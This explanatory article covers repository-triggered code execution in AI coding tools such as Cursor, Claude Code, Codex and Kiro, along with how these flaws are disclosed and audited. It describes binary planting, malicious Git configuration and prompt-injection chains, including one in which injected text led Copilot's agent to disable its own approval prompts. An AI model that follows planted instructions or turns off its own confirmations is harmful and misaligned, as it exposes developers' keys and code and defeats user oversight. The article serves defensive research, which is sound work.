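# Zero-day flaws in AI coding tools: how a repository can run code unasked, and how such flaws are reported, disclosed and fixed

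## What an AI coding tool does when it opens a repository

An AI coding tool is an editor, desktop app or command-line program in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. Examples include Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Kiro. Developers use these tools to open repositories, which are project folders with their version history, usually managed by the program Git and often written by strangers. When a developer opened a repository in Cursor on Windows, Cursor started any file named git.exe at the top level of the folder, without a click or a warning, and kept starting it for as long as the project stayed open. Mindgard, an AI security firm, reported the flaw and published the full details seven months later, on 14 July 2026, in *Cursor 0day*, when there was still no fix. Cursor fixed the flaw that August, according to an update the company added to its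 post *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*.

### From "open folder" to the first usable screen

When a development tool opens a folder, it also starts programs, because it needs facts about the project that only other programs can supply and because developers like their builds and checks to run automatically. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) made this point about Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the editor that Cursor is based on. Installing a project's dependencies, building it, testing it and debugging it all execute code from the project. A small edit can do so too, less obviously, if the editor then loads a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) from the project folder instead of the one the developer installed.

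AI coding tools do all this and also do start-up work of their own. Most go through some version of the steps below, though the order varies.

**Finding helper programs.** Nearly every coding tool needs Git. If a tool starts Git by name alone instead of by its full path, the operating system looks through a series of folders and runs the first match. On Windows, as The Hacker News explained in its account of the Cursor case, that search can include the folder the tool is working in, which here is the stranger's repository. In an attack called binary planting, an attacker places a program where a tool's search for a trusted program will find it first. The git.exe flaw is an example.

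**Querying Git.** The tool then uses Git to find the project's root folder and the files that have changed. Mindgard's process log recorded Cursor's request for the root folder's location, which went to the planted file. Even a query that only returns a line of text carries a risk, because a program has to produce the text and a repository can sometimes determine which one. Manifold Security found that a repository could name its own program to run in place of a helper that several agents start when they begin work. According to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, the repository's program ran before any authentication or safety check.

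**Reading project settings.** Repositories carry settings so that everyone on a team gets the same tools and formatting rules. Some settings are paths to programs. Others are environment variables, which are named values that programs started later inherit. One of these, PATH, lists the folders where the system looks for programs. *Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes tests in which researchers changed PATH through a project's settings file, causing Claude Code's automatic Git calls to run a file from the repository. The user had to trust the project first, but the attack worked without a response from the model or approval of a shell command. Blocking changes to PATH alone would not prevent this kind of attack, because any program can use its own environment variables in ways that lead to code execution.

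**Starting tasks.** A task is a saved command, such as "build the project", and its definition is stored in the repository. VS Code's task format allows a task to run when the folder opens. In January 2026, Jamf Threat Labs described attacks that used this feature. The repositories were often disguised as recruitment assignments, and their task files downloaded and ran malware once the victim had trusted the folder. In February 2026, VS Code turned automatic tasks off by default, according to Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026).

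**Starting MCP servers and hooks.** An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Some servers are remote web services, while others run locally on the developer's machine. A configuration file in the repository can specify which local program to start. Datadog's researchers found that Codex started this program as soon as the user trusted the project, whether or not the agent ever used the server. *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026) reported the same behavior in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Hooks are commands that run at fixed points in an agent's session, such as when it starts. Codex now requires the user to review each hook's exact definition, but this review does not cover the contents of a script that the definition points to, nor does it cover MCP servers.

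At some point the tool may ask whether the user trusts the folder's contents, but code from the repository may already have run by then. GitHub Copilot CLI, for example, ran a git.exe from the project folder before showing its trust prompt, according to The Hacker News's summary of research by the security firm Cymulate. Datadog's two routes to running code worked only after the user had agreed to trust the folder. An attacker gains much the same either way, but vendors treat the two cases very differently.

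### What the code can reach

A program that starts in this way runs with the developer's permissions. It can read the source code on the machine, which may belong to an employer. It can usually also read the tokens that give access to cloud accounts and the SSH keys, which are files that let a developer log in to servers and code hosts without a password. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) adds signed-in sessions and describes how an attacker could move from one laptop into a company's build systems and cloud. Dias identified another route in 2021, in which the attacker tampers with the software the developer is writing to reach the people who install it.

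By default, an agent in VS Code has all the permissions of the user's account, so Microsoft has begun to offer a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what the agent's commands can access. The experimental version of February 2026 confined commands to the project folder and blocked network access unless the user allowed it. It worked on macOS and Linux but had no effect on Windows. It also covered only the terminal commands that the agent issues, so it would not restrict a helper program that the editor itself starts.

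### Workspace Trust

Microsoft's attempt to control all the ways a repository can run code through a single mechanism predates coding agents. Until 2021, the VS Code team added a separate warning for each newly found way, such as scripts embedded in Jupyter notebooks or ESLint, a JavaScript linter that ran when the project loaded. Dias called this a losing game of "Whack-a-Mole". Workspace Trust, introduced in version 1.57 in mid-2021, replaced these warnings with a single decision per folder. Its aim, according to the product roadmap quoted in Visual Studio Magazine (2021), was to let people clone a repository and read its source without any unauthorised code running.

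The prompt asks whether the user trusts the *authors* because an editor cannot tell whether code is malicious, but the user may well know whether it came from a colleague or a stranger on the internet. An untrusted folder opens in restricted mode. Visual Studio Code's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, covers six kinds of feature. It includes AI agents because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were the user's instruction.

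| Feature | How a repository could use it | In restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Any file the agent reads may carry a prompt injection | Agents do not run |
| Terminal | The shell may load scripts or variables from the folder | VS Code asks for trust before opening one |
| Tasks | Shared task definitions can start scripts and programs | VS Code asks for trust before running or even listing them |
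| Debugging | A debug session can launch programs | VS Code asks for trust first |
| Workspace settings | Some settings are paths to programs | VS Code ignores a set of them |
| Extensions | Project settings may point an extension at a malicious program | Off, or limited, unless the extension's author has declared support |

The team has changed its mind more than once about when to ask users whether they trust a folder. Early designs in 2021 quietly opened folders in restricted mode and delayed the question for as long as possible. Testers ignored the notification, and people in user studies thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. The released version therefore showed a large dialog before anything else, and users learned to click through it.

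Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) covered a long argument about that habit after the Jamf findings. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team argued that the victims had dismissed a plain warning about exactly this risk. Critics replied that the warning read like boilerplate, and one long-time user admitted to not knowing precisely what restricted mode was. Imms also doubted that VS Code would ever open everything in restricted mode, because that would add to the confusion. Within months it nearly did so. Since version 1.126, which Visual Studio Code (2026) dates to 24 June, new folders open in restricted mode, with a banner instead of the dialog. GitHub (2026) described the idea as browsing a folder safely first and trusting it when ready.

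This is an improvement for someone who only wants to read code. It helps less if they want an agent to work on the code, because agents stay off until the user grants trust, which enables everything in the table at once. A malicious extension can also ignore restricted mode.

Cursor inherited Workspace Trust from VS Code but shipped with it turned off, as Oasis Security reported in September 2025. In its July 2026 reply to Mindgard, Cursor described the feature as a protection that works "when enabled".

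Command-line agents have their own trust prompts. Claude Code shows one when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't yet trusted. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also documents a separate approval prompt for the MCP servers in a project's main MCP file. But Sergey found in May 2026 that accepting the folder prompt was enough to start project-defined servers, and attributed this partly to inconsistent rules about which settings files count. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, trusting a folder in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI also covers every later change to it, including changes that somebody else makes and the developer merely downloads.

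### With the model and without it

In the git.exe flaw, Cursor's ordinary program code ran the file without involving the language model, and would have done so even if the user had never typed a prompt. The same is true of a task that runs when the repository is opened and of an MCP server that starts before the first message. All three are kinds of software flaw that existed before AI coding tools.

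Prompt injection works differently, because the failure is in the model. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that begins when a developer gives the agent a routine job, such as tidying up the code. The agent reads the project's files for context, and one of them contains a sentence that an attacker wrote to look like a project requirement. The model receives the developer's request and the file's contents as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. If the model follows the planted sentence, the agent may run commands, edit files or send data out with the developer's permissions, even if the file contains no program.

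Writers often fail to distinguish flaws in the program from flaws in the model. Liu and colleagues cite a Claude Code flaw in which a configuration file ran code before the trust dialog and before any prompt. They attribute it, along with several others, to the model's inability to separate instructions from data, although by their own description no model had to misread anything. The distinction matters for repair because a vendor can make a program look for Git in the right place, but nobody has a comparably clean way to stop a model from following instructions in the data it reads. The two kinds of flaw can also combine. In Amazon's Kiro, an agent could write a task file that then ran automatically when the folder opened.

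In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) collected 446 Reddit posts in which developers raised security or privacy problems with AI coding tools. They concluded that most of the problems came from the design of the system around the model, such as what data it could reach and which actions it could take unchecked. Because the posts cover only what users noticed and complained about, they would rarely include a flaw that silently runs code when the tool opens a repository, so they can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

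The phrase "agent-driven" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the victim's own coding agent carries out the attack, steered by text in the repository. It can also mean that the attacker uses AI agents to find flaws and write the code that exploits them, in which case the flaw itself may have nothing to do with AI. The git.exe flaw is not agent-driven in the first sense, but an attacker could use an agent to find similar flaws.

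### Who handles a flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that someone knows about but that has no fix available to users. The git.exe flaw was a zero-day from December 2025, when Mindgard found it, until August 2026. Several parties with different interests affect what happens during such a period.

The *finder* discovers the flaw and decides whom to tell. Most finders prefer coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and both agree when to publish. Mindgard describes the usual process as follows. The finder reports the flaw, the two sides discuss it and agree on its severity, engineers investigate and write a fix, and the details become public only after users receive the fix. Full disclosure means publishing all technical details whether or not a fix exists. Mindgard called it "the nuclear option" and chose it after months without a substantive answer.

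The *vendor* makes the product and is normally the only party that can fix it. Many vendors pay rewards, or bounties, for valid reports through a *bounty platform*; Cursor uses HackerOne. Either the platform or the vendor does the triage, which is the first sorting of reports by validity, scope and severity. A report can be rejected at triage for reasons other than being wrong. Cursor, for instance, ruled Mindgard's report out of scope because customers choose which repositories they open.

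A *coordinator* is a neutral go-between used when a finder cannot reach a vendor or when a flaw affects many vendors. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

A *CNA*, or CVE Numbering Authority, is a body authorised to issue CVE records, which are public, numbered entries that give each vulnerability a common reference. A vendor may be its own CNA, as Amazon Web Services was when it assigned the number for the Kiro flaw. VulnCheck, an outside security company, published the record for the git.exe flaw, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), three days after Mindgard went public. The record credits Mindgard as the finder. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then added a short assessment, noting that a working demonstration existed.

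*Users*, and the administrators who look after their machines, come last in this chain and bear the risk throughout. They can update, isolate unfamiliar repositories or stop using a tool, but only if someone tells them there is a reason to, which does not always happen. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that Cursor's command-line agent ran a repository's commands before asking whether the user trusted it. Cursor shipped a fix within three days, but closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. The first public account came on 10 August, when Manifold published its findings.

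## Finding what a tool runs before the user agrees

Developers can check for themselves whether a tool runs a repository's code too early, because the operating system can record every program the tool starts. Reading that record requires no access to the tool's source code and no knowledge of language models. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, reproduced a log of the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before its trust prompt. A single line in the log, a routine `git status`, was enough to make Nizry suspect a flaw.

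### How to run the audit

The audit needs a virtual machine with no real credentials on it, a small test repository, and a process monitor, which logs each new process. Mindgard used Process Monitor, from Microsoft's Sysinternals collection, to record the git.exe flaw.

1. Open a folder that the tool has never trusted, and stop at the trust prompt. Save the log before answering. Save it again after accepting, after sending the agent a first message, and after leaving the project open for a while. Then repeat with a fresh copy and refuse the prompt.
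2. For each process in the log, note the full path of the program file, the process that started it, its arguments, its working folder and its environment variables.
3. Ask whether the repository could have chosen any of these. It could do so by containing a file with the right name, through a setting that the tool reads, or through a setting that the newly started program reads.
4. Put a harmless marker in that place, such as a script that only writes the time to a file, and open the folder again. If a time appears in the file while the trust prompt is still waiting, the tool has a case of execution before consent.

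The refusal test is worth running because Visual Studio 2019 would have failed it. In his March 2022 advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, Justin Steven found that a malicious folder could run code in Visual Studio even when the user saw a warning and chose not to open the project.

The log also has to include processes that the agent starts indirectly. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* (2026) explains that when Git runs a command from its configuration, that command is a child of Git and a grandchild of the agent. (grith sells software that supervises agents at the level of the operating system.) An auditor who looks only at processes the agent started directly will see a harmless request for the project's status. Some flaws appear only when the user calls a particular feature, such as a code review, so the auditor has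 to test each feature that touches the repository in a separate run.

A tool that seems to work normally may still be unsafe. When Datadog Security Labs changed PATH through a project's settings, the substitute program could pass each request on to the real Git, and Claude Code kept working as usual. Datadog recommends monitoring a process's parentage, resolved path, working folder, environment and timing together, because legitimate Git and MCP activity makes any one of these signals noisy on its own.

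If the marker stays empty, the auditor has to show that the trap worked. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, did this for Claude Code 2.1.259. paddo pointed a Git setting at a timestamp script and started Claude Code in the folder, and the script did not run. Running a plain `git status` in the same folder then triggered the script once, which showed that the trap worked and Claude Code had avoided it. The result holds only for the mode in which Claude Code answers a single prompt and exits. paddo did not test the paid cloud review, where an outside researcher still had an open finding.

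Datadog Security Labs' diagram of its tests, *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, shows results for Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 on macOS. These results may not hold for the next release or on Windows.

Some researchers also read the program file itself. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), a study by the security firm Cymulate, describes a function in Cursor CLI's bundled code that looked for a helper program without giving its full path. Finding something in the file is good evidence, but a search that finds nothing shows little. grith searched the Claude Code and Codex programs for the names of two Git settings that protect against, or enable, an attack. Claude Code contained both and Codex contained neither, but OpenAI had already blocked that attack in Codex by other means.

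Finally, the trust prompt itself depends on reading files. Claude Code relied partly on a small Git file called commondir to decide whether a folder was already trusted, and did not check the file's contents. According to OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), a crafted repository could use this to bypass the prompt and run code. A process log alone would show that code ran without a prompt but not why, which is a reason to log file access too, as Nizry did.

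### Search order on Windows

Binary planting works on Windows when a tool runs "git" without giving its full path, because Windows may search the current working folder before the folders listed in PATH, where the installed Git normally is. A tool that has just opened a stranger's repository often uses it as the working folder, and an ordinary clone can include the planted file.

There is strong evidence that this happened in Cursor. Mindgard renamed the Windows Calculator to git.exe, put it in a test repository and opened the folder in Cursor. Calculator windows kept opening. In the process log, the parent is Cursor.exe and the program file is the git.exe in the test repository, so Cursor itself started the planted file. The command line is `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`, the routine query for the root folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), the official record of the flaw, adds that Cursor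 ran the planted file at start-up and then on a timer.

Mindgard wrote that Cursor tries several locations for Git, including the open project, but the reason it looked there is less certain. Cursor's own code might have contained a list of locations, or Cursor might have given Windows only the name `git` to search for. When The Hacker News asked, Mindgard's founder Peter Garraghan said he thought the second explanation was more likely but had not verified it. The command line in the log begins with just `git`, which is consistent with that explanation, although a program can locate a file itself and still pass on the short name.

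Cursor's later description of its fix, the closest thing to an official account of the cause, also suggests that the Windows search was responsible. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a thread on its forum, the company wrote that the editor now finds Git by a validated absolute path and that Windows no longer searches the opened folder for programs.

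A caption in a Cyber Security News article suggests another condition, that the planted file runs only if the real git.exe is missing. If so, most developers would have been safe, since most have Git installed. But Mindgard mentioned no such condition, and under the search order Garraghan had in mind, the planted file would run whether or not the real one existed. The caption is weak evidence, and an auditor could settle the point by running the test with and without Git installed.

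It is also unclear how the flaw interacted with Workspace Trust. Cursor recommended the feature as a protection, but Mindgard did not test it, and it would work only if Cursor checked for trust before querying Git. Users on the default settings saw no trust prompt either way, because Workspace Trust was off. Mindgard's last test before the details came out in July was in April 2026, on version 3.2.16. Cursor had reached version 3.11 by July.

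Cursor was one of several tools with this weakness. Kalendarov and colleagues reported in June 2026 that four others on Windows also picked up programs from the project folder:

- GitHub Copilot CLI ran a planted git.exe or which.exe during start-up, before it showed its trust prompt.
- Gemini CLI ran a planted git.exe while initialising, if the user had started it from inside the project folder.
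- The Codex desktop app ran a planted git.exe when the user opened the folder, outside the sandbox that confines the agent's own commands.
- Cursor CLI ran a planted npx.exe, named after a launcher for JavaScript packages, once the user had restarted the tool and sent any message. The tool wanted npx in order to start a language server, a helper that analyses code.

Only the Copilot result is explicitly a case of code running before a trust prompt. In Cursor CLI, the user had already started a conversation, but an ordinary message doesn't give permission to run a program from the repository. The list also shows that an audit should cover more than git.exe. Kalendarov and colleagues name where.exe, docker.exe and node.exe as other files that don't belong in a project folder. It is better to take the names from the tool's own process log, because a file in the repository could stand in for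 any program the tool requests by short name.

The same weakness was found in 2020 in Git Credential Manager Core, a helper that stores a developer's logins for Git, and received the number CVE-2020-26233. During a recursive clone, which also downloads any repositories nested inside the main one, the helper could run a git.exe from the top level of the repository. The security firm Blaze demonstrated this with a renamed Calculator, and Mindgard did the same with Cursor more than five years later.

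### Git's own configuration

A tool can start the genuine Git from the right location and still run an attacker's command. Git keeps each project's records in a folder called .git. This folder includes a configuration file, and some settings in that file are commands for Git to run.

Checking every file in a large project for changes is slow, so Git can instead use a helper program that lists the files changed since a given time. The setting core.fsmonitor holds the command that starts this helper. Git runs the command whenever it refreshes its index, the list of files it tracks, which happens during both `git status` and `git diff`. An attacker who controls the configuration file can set core.fsmonitor to any command.

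Steven explained in 2022 why core.fsmonitor suits an attacker better than Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs on a particular action, such as saving a commit. On many systems, a hook's file must also be marked as executable. core.fsmonitor has neither limitation. Its command runs during `git status`, which editors run unasked to show which files have changed, as do shell prompts that display the state of the project. Steven found the weakness in Visual Studio, Atom, several JetBrains editors, VS Code and a number of shell prompts.

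Coding agents run the same commands, for much the same reason. According to paddo, they fetch the current branch and the changed files when they open a folder, so that the model starts with a description of the project. Manifold Security published the resulting flaws on 1 September 2026 under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold had eight findings in seven agents, four of them unpatched at publication. In each case the command ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

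| Agent | Affected versions | When the repository's command ran | On 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | 2.1.193 confirmed | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | 2.1.252 confirmed | Before the trust prompt appeared | Unpatched |
| Codex | Command-line version 0.102.0 to 0.130.0; also the desktop apps | While Codex collected information about the repository | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
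| Cursor | No version numbers in the published list | On opening the folder | Fixed |
| goose | All before 1.44.0 | On the `goose review` command, before any contact with the model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | 0.2.93 and 1.0.13 confirmed | On the first keystroke | Unpatched |
| Hermes Agent | 0.18.2 and 0.21.0 confirmed | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Unpatched |
| Qwen Code | 0.19.6 and 0.22.3 confirmed | Before the user had logged in | Unpatched |

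The flaws in the table differ more in when the command runs than in what causes it to run. An auditor who opened a folder in goose and watched for ten minutes would have found nothing, because the command didn't run until a review. With Grok Build, the log would have shown nothing suspicious until someone pressed a key.

core.fsmonitor is also only one setting of many. OpenAI published three records of its own for Codex on the same day, each about a different one. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* covers core.fsmonitor. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* concerns core.hooksPath, which tells Git to take its hooks from another folder, possibly one supplied by the attacker. The third, Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19593*, involves filters, which are programs that Git uses to convert a file's contents. In that case Codex's desktop app ran the attacker's program when the user opened the folder, with no trust prompt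 and no involvement of the model.

Nizry's second round with Claude Code shows how much work it can take to decide whether a Git command is dangerous. Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from running `git status` before the trust prompt, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands then, including `git log`. Nizry first tried a setting that names a pager, a program for scrolling through long output. It failed because Claude Code captures Git's output instead of showing it in a terminal, so Git never starts a pager. A setting that names an external comparison program also failed, because Claude Code ran `git log` without the option that lets Git use such a program.

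A less obvious combination of two settings worked. One made `git log` check the cryptographic signatures on commits, and the other named the program to check them with. The repository needed at least one signed commit, which is easy to add. So you can't tell from a command's name in the log whether a repository can use it to run code. That also depends on the options the tool passes, whether there is a terminal, and even what is in the project's history. Failing to find a route in an afternoon is therefore weak evidence that a command is safe.

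GitSpawn's main limit is that the repository must reach the victim with its .git folder already inside, for instance in a zip archive, on a shared drive, through a sync folder or on a USB stick. When a developer clones a repository, Git creates a new .git folder and does not copy the original's configuration file. Fetching or pulling later changes does not copy it either. All of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip, according to paddo. GitSpawn is therefore a greater danger to a contractor who receives a client's code as an archive than to someone who browses public projects. A planted git.exe, by contrast, is an ordinary file, so any clone copies it.

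Steven described an exception involving bare repositories, which are Git folders without a working copy of the files. Somebody can store one in a subfolder of a normal repository, and cloning the normal repository copies it too. Running Git at the top level is then safe, but running it inside that subfolder makes Git use the bare repository's configuration. Git 2.38.0, released in October 2022, added a setting called safe.bareRepository that can block such repositories, but it is off by default.

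grith tested whether this setting helps against the archive route, using Git 2.43.0 and a harmless marker. It did not: the marker command ran with the setting on, just as it did in stock Git. Starting Git with core.fsmonitor blanked did stop it. grith has a product to sell in this area, but the test is short and anyone can repeat it. A developer who turned on safe.bareRepository and assumed that the matter was closed would be mistaken.

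### Project files that start tasks or servers

In the cases above, an attacker subverts a request for Git. Some project files offer a more direct route because they are meant to hold commands for the tool to run. In a process log, these commands usually appear as a shell or interpreter started by the editor, with arguments that match a line in the repository.

The clearest case is Cursor's treatment of tasks. Oasis Security found that Cursor had Workspace Trust off by default, so it immediately ran tasks set to run when a folder opens, which VS Code would have held back until the user trusted the folder. There was no faulty code to find, because the task feature worked as designed and so did the trust feature when switched on. An audit would have caught the problem at once, but only if the auditor used the default settings rather than an editor they had already hardened.

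Servers raise the same problem as tasks. In 2025 Cursor patched a flaw in which a file in the repository started an attacker's server when the user opened the project. Infosecurity Magazine lists it as CVE-2025-64109, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Codex CLI (CVE-2025-61260) and the code editor Zed (CVE-2025-68433) had related flaws, in which a project's configuration could start MCP servers.

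Claude Code had such a flaw too, CVE-2025-59536. Since Anthropic's patch of October 2025, its MCP servers start only after the trust prompt has appeared. But Sergey pointed out that Anthropic did not revisit the settings that let a project approve its own servers. Before version 2.1, the prompt included an explicit warning that a project's MCP file could execute code. Later versions dropped the warning, so a user who clicked "trust" had less reason to expect a program to start. It helps to copy the prompt's text into the audit notes next to the list of processes, so that a reader can compare what the user agreed to with what happened.

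Along with the Git flaw, Nizry reported two other ways that Claude Code's own project settings could run code before the user agreed. One setting names a script that fetches the user's API key, the password-like code for Anthropic's service, and Claude Code ran that script on start-up before showing the trust prompt. Hooks in the same settings file could also run before the prompt. By version 2.0.71, in December 2025, Anthropic had made both wait until the user accepted the prompt.

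Datadog published a search that developers can use to check a repository's usual configuration files for hooks, server definitions, automatic tasks and risky environment variables. It finds places to investigate, but a clean result is weak evidence that the repository is safe. A setting can refer to a script elsewhere in the project, and an innocent-looking program can sit in a folder that a changed PATH puts first. The reviewer has to find every hiding place, because an attacker needs only one. Auditing the tool is a better use of time than inspecting repositories, because one audit per version covers every repository the tool will open.

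### Set-up steps for agents

Some commands exist only because agents need them. Git can keep a second working copy of a project in a separate folder, called a worktree, and Cursor's command-line agent can work there without disturbing the files the developer is editing. A new worktree holds only what Git tracks, so it lacks installed packages and build results, and the agent can do little until something restores them.

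Cursor's command-line agent ran a set-up step before the trust prompt, which caused the flaw that Manifold reported in July 2026. A file in the repository lists the step's commands, and the agent passed the file's contents straight to a shell. A user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, gives installing the project's packages as a typical example, but Cursor did not restrict what the commands could be. Git tracks the file, so an ordinary clone delivers it and, unlike GitSpawn, the attack does not depend on archives.

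Cursor's code always ran the set-up step under an internal policy that disables the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. Cursor's build of 23 July 2026 stopped the set-up commands from running until the user accepted the trust prompt. According to Manifold, the commands could still run outside the sandbox in August once the user trusted the folder.

The user also had to start the agent with the option for a separate worktree. Someone who audited the agent in its normal mode would not have seen the set-up step. A cautious developer is arguably more likely to choose this option, because it is meant to keep the agent away from their files.

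The forum report shows that a user may want a tool to run commands without asking. The user filed a bug because version 3.1.17 of the Cursor editor asked for approval before running the set-up commands. Set-up used to be automatic, and the user wanted it to be automatic again.

### Why these flaws recur

VS Code solved the core.fsmonitor problem in December 2021 by no longer running Git in a folder until the user trusted it. This protection depends on Workspace Trust, so a product that copies VS Code's code and turns Workspace Trust off presumably loses it, even if nobody on the team ever looked at the Git code. Tasks that run on opening became dangerous in Cursor in the same way. The search for git.exe may have a different origin. Garraghan told The Hacker News that VS Code does not behave like this and that Cursor introduced the pattern after the split. Nobody else seems to have confirmed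 that, but if it is true, a fork's developers have to re-check both what they removed and what they added.

Command-line agents were mostly written from scratch, so inherited defaults cannot explain their flaws. However, they all use Git, which is designed on the assumption that a repository's configuration reflects its owner's wishes. Steven reported that Git's security team broadly agreed with him that commands in the configuration are features, and that a tool is at fault if it runs Git on an untrusted folder. Some of the vendors he contacted thought Git should be safe to run anywhere. He sympathised but doubted that this was achievable. He quotes a 2017 message in which a contributor to Git's mailing list warned that a great many settings can run commands, and that anyone who tried to mark the unsafe ones individually would probably miss some.

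Tool makers who filter out dangerous settings one at a time face the same difficulty at every place where their code calls Git. paddo traces Claude Code's second GitSpawn finding to this. Anthropic added the cloud review after an earlier fix, and the review called Git without removing the setting that Manifold exploited. Cursor likewise added its worktree step five months after fixing CVE-2025-64109, and the step took a command from a file in the same project directory.

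Agents also run these old tools far more often than people do. An agent runs Git at the start of a session, before the developer has typed anything, and may run it again for a review or a new worktree. A developer who unpacks a stranger's archive without an agent may read a few files and never run Git.

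## Tracing attacks that the developer's own agent carries out

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker supplies only text, and the developer's own agent follows it using a tool it already has permission to use, such as the one that writes files. An ordinary feature of the editor then runs a command as a result of the new file or setting.

Each step of such an attack can look reasonable by itself. Agents have to read and write files, and editors have run saved tasks for years. To defend against the attack, a designer has to find a step they can remove without making the agent useless.

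### How a README could become a command in Kiro

Kiro, Amazon's AI IDE, is built on VS Code and had a flaw of this kind until version 0.11. Kalendarov and colleagues reported it to Amazon on 2 February 2026, and it later received the identifier CVE-2026-10591.

1. A developer opens a project in Kiro and trusts it. The project may be the developer's own.
2. The developer gives the agent a job that involves reading, such as explaining the README or looking something up on the web. One of the files or pages contains an attacker's instruction to create a task file.
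3. The agent follows the instruction and creates the file with its writing tool. Kiro doesn't ask for approval, because the tool can write anywhere in the project, including the folder that holds the editor's settings.
4. Nothing visible happens, and the developer eventually closes the project.
5. The next time the developer opens it, Kiro finds a task marked to run on opening and runs it with the developer's full permissions. There is no warning, because the developer trusted the folder long ago.

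The delay makes the attack hard to trace. A process log from the last step would show the editor running a task from the developer's own project, which is normal. An investigator would also need a record of who wrote the task file and when.

Amazon could have broken the chain at several points. It could have tried to keep hostile text away from the model. VS Code's restricted mode does this for a stranger's repository by turning agents off, but it doesn't help when the agent reads a hostile web page while working in a project that the developer rightly trusts. Hostile text can also come from unexpected places. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes instructions hidden in file names, which the vendor declined to fix because it expected Workspace Trust to prevent the attack. Liu and colleagues' 2026 article lists a similar flaw in the AI IDE Windsurf, and one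 in Cursor before version 2.0 in which visiting a web page was enough to make the agent run commands. An agent that never read anything untrusted would be safe from all of these, but it would be little use for software development.

Amazon chose to restrict the writing tool instead. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) gives the cause as insufficient restrictions on writes to "execution-sensitive paths", meaning files that the editor may later run commands from. Since version 0.11, Kiro's agent has needed the user's explicit approval to change these files. Users of older versions have no workaround. This is a good place to stop the attack, because Kiro asks about every write to the task file and so doesn't have to detect attacks. The protection does depend on the user reading the question carefully.

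Kiro could also have stopped running tasks automatically, as VS Code did by default the same month, or asked for trust again whenever the task file changed. Either measure would have covered a malicious task file whether the agent wrote it or it arrived with a teammate's changes.

Sandboxing the agent's commands would not have helped, because the editor, not the agent, ran the task. Pillar Security found the same weakness in Cursor's desktop editor, where the agent could write the configuration for Cursor's hooks and a component outside the sandbox would then run them. Pillar advises treating a file as part of the security boundary if anything outside the sandbox will later execute it, even if the file is in a folder where the agent normally works. Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-48124, in version 3.0.0.

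The agent can also plant a program. According to Kalendarov and colleagues, the writing tool in Cursor CLI on Windows could turn encoded text into a working executable without the developer's approval, while the screen showed what looked like a plain text file. An attacker could inject an instruction that made the agent create npx.exe this way, and Cursor CLI would run it after its next restart. The attack needed only a paragraph in a README or on a documentation page, whereas binary planting normally requires a repository that already contains a suspicious program, which a careful developer might notice.

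### An agent that could switch off its own approvals

The attack on Kiro could not finish until the developer reopened the project, but CVE-2025-53773 let an attack on GitHub Copilot finish in a single session. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, describes how Copilot's agent in VS Code could write to project files without approval, with changes saved to disk immediately. One of those files held the project's settings, where an experimental option, present in ordinary installations, could turn off every confirmation that Copilot would otherwise request.

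An injected instruction could therefore have the agent add that setting and then run a terminal command. Copilot's safeguard against unwanted commands was to ask the user, and it failed because the agent could edit the file that controlled it. Microsoft could have prevented this by keeping approval settings somewhere the agent can't write, or by requiring approval to change them. Embrace The Red recommended going further and having a person approve every file change before it takes effect, and noted that many other editors already worked that way.

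Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025 and released a fix in August. At least two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk, had found the flaw independently. Embrace The Red also told Microsoft about other files that the agent could write to with similar results, including task files and MCP server definitions. Developers often run several agents on one project, so an agent under attack might also rewrite another agent's configuration, for instance by adding to the list of commands the other agent may run without asking.

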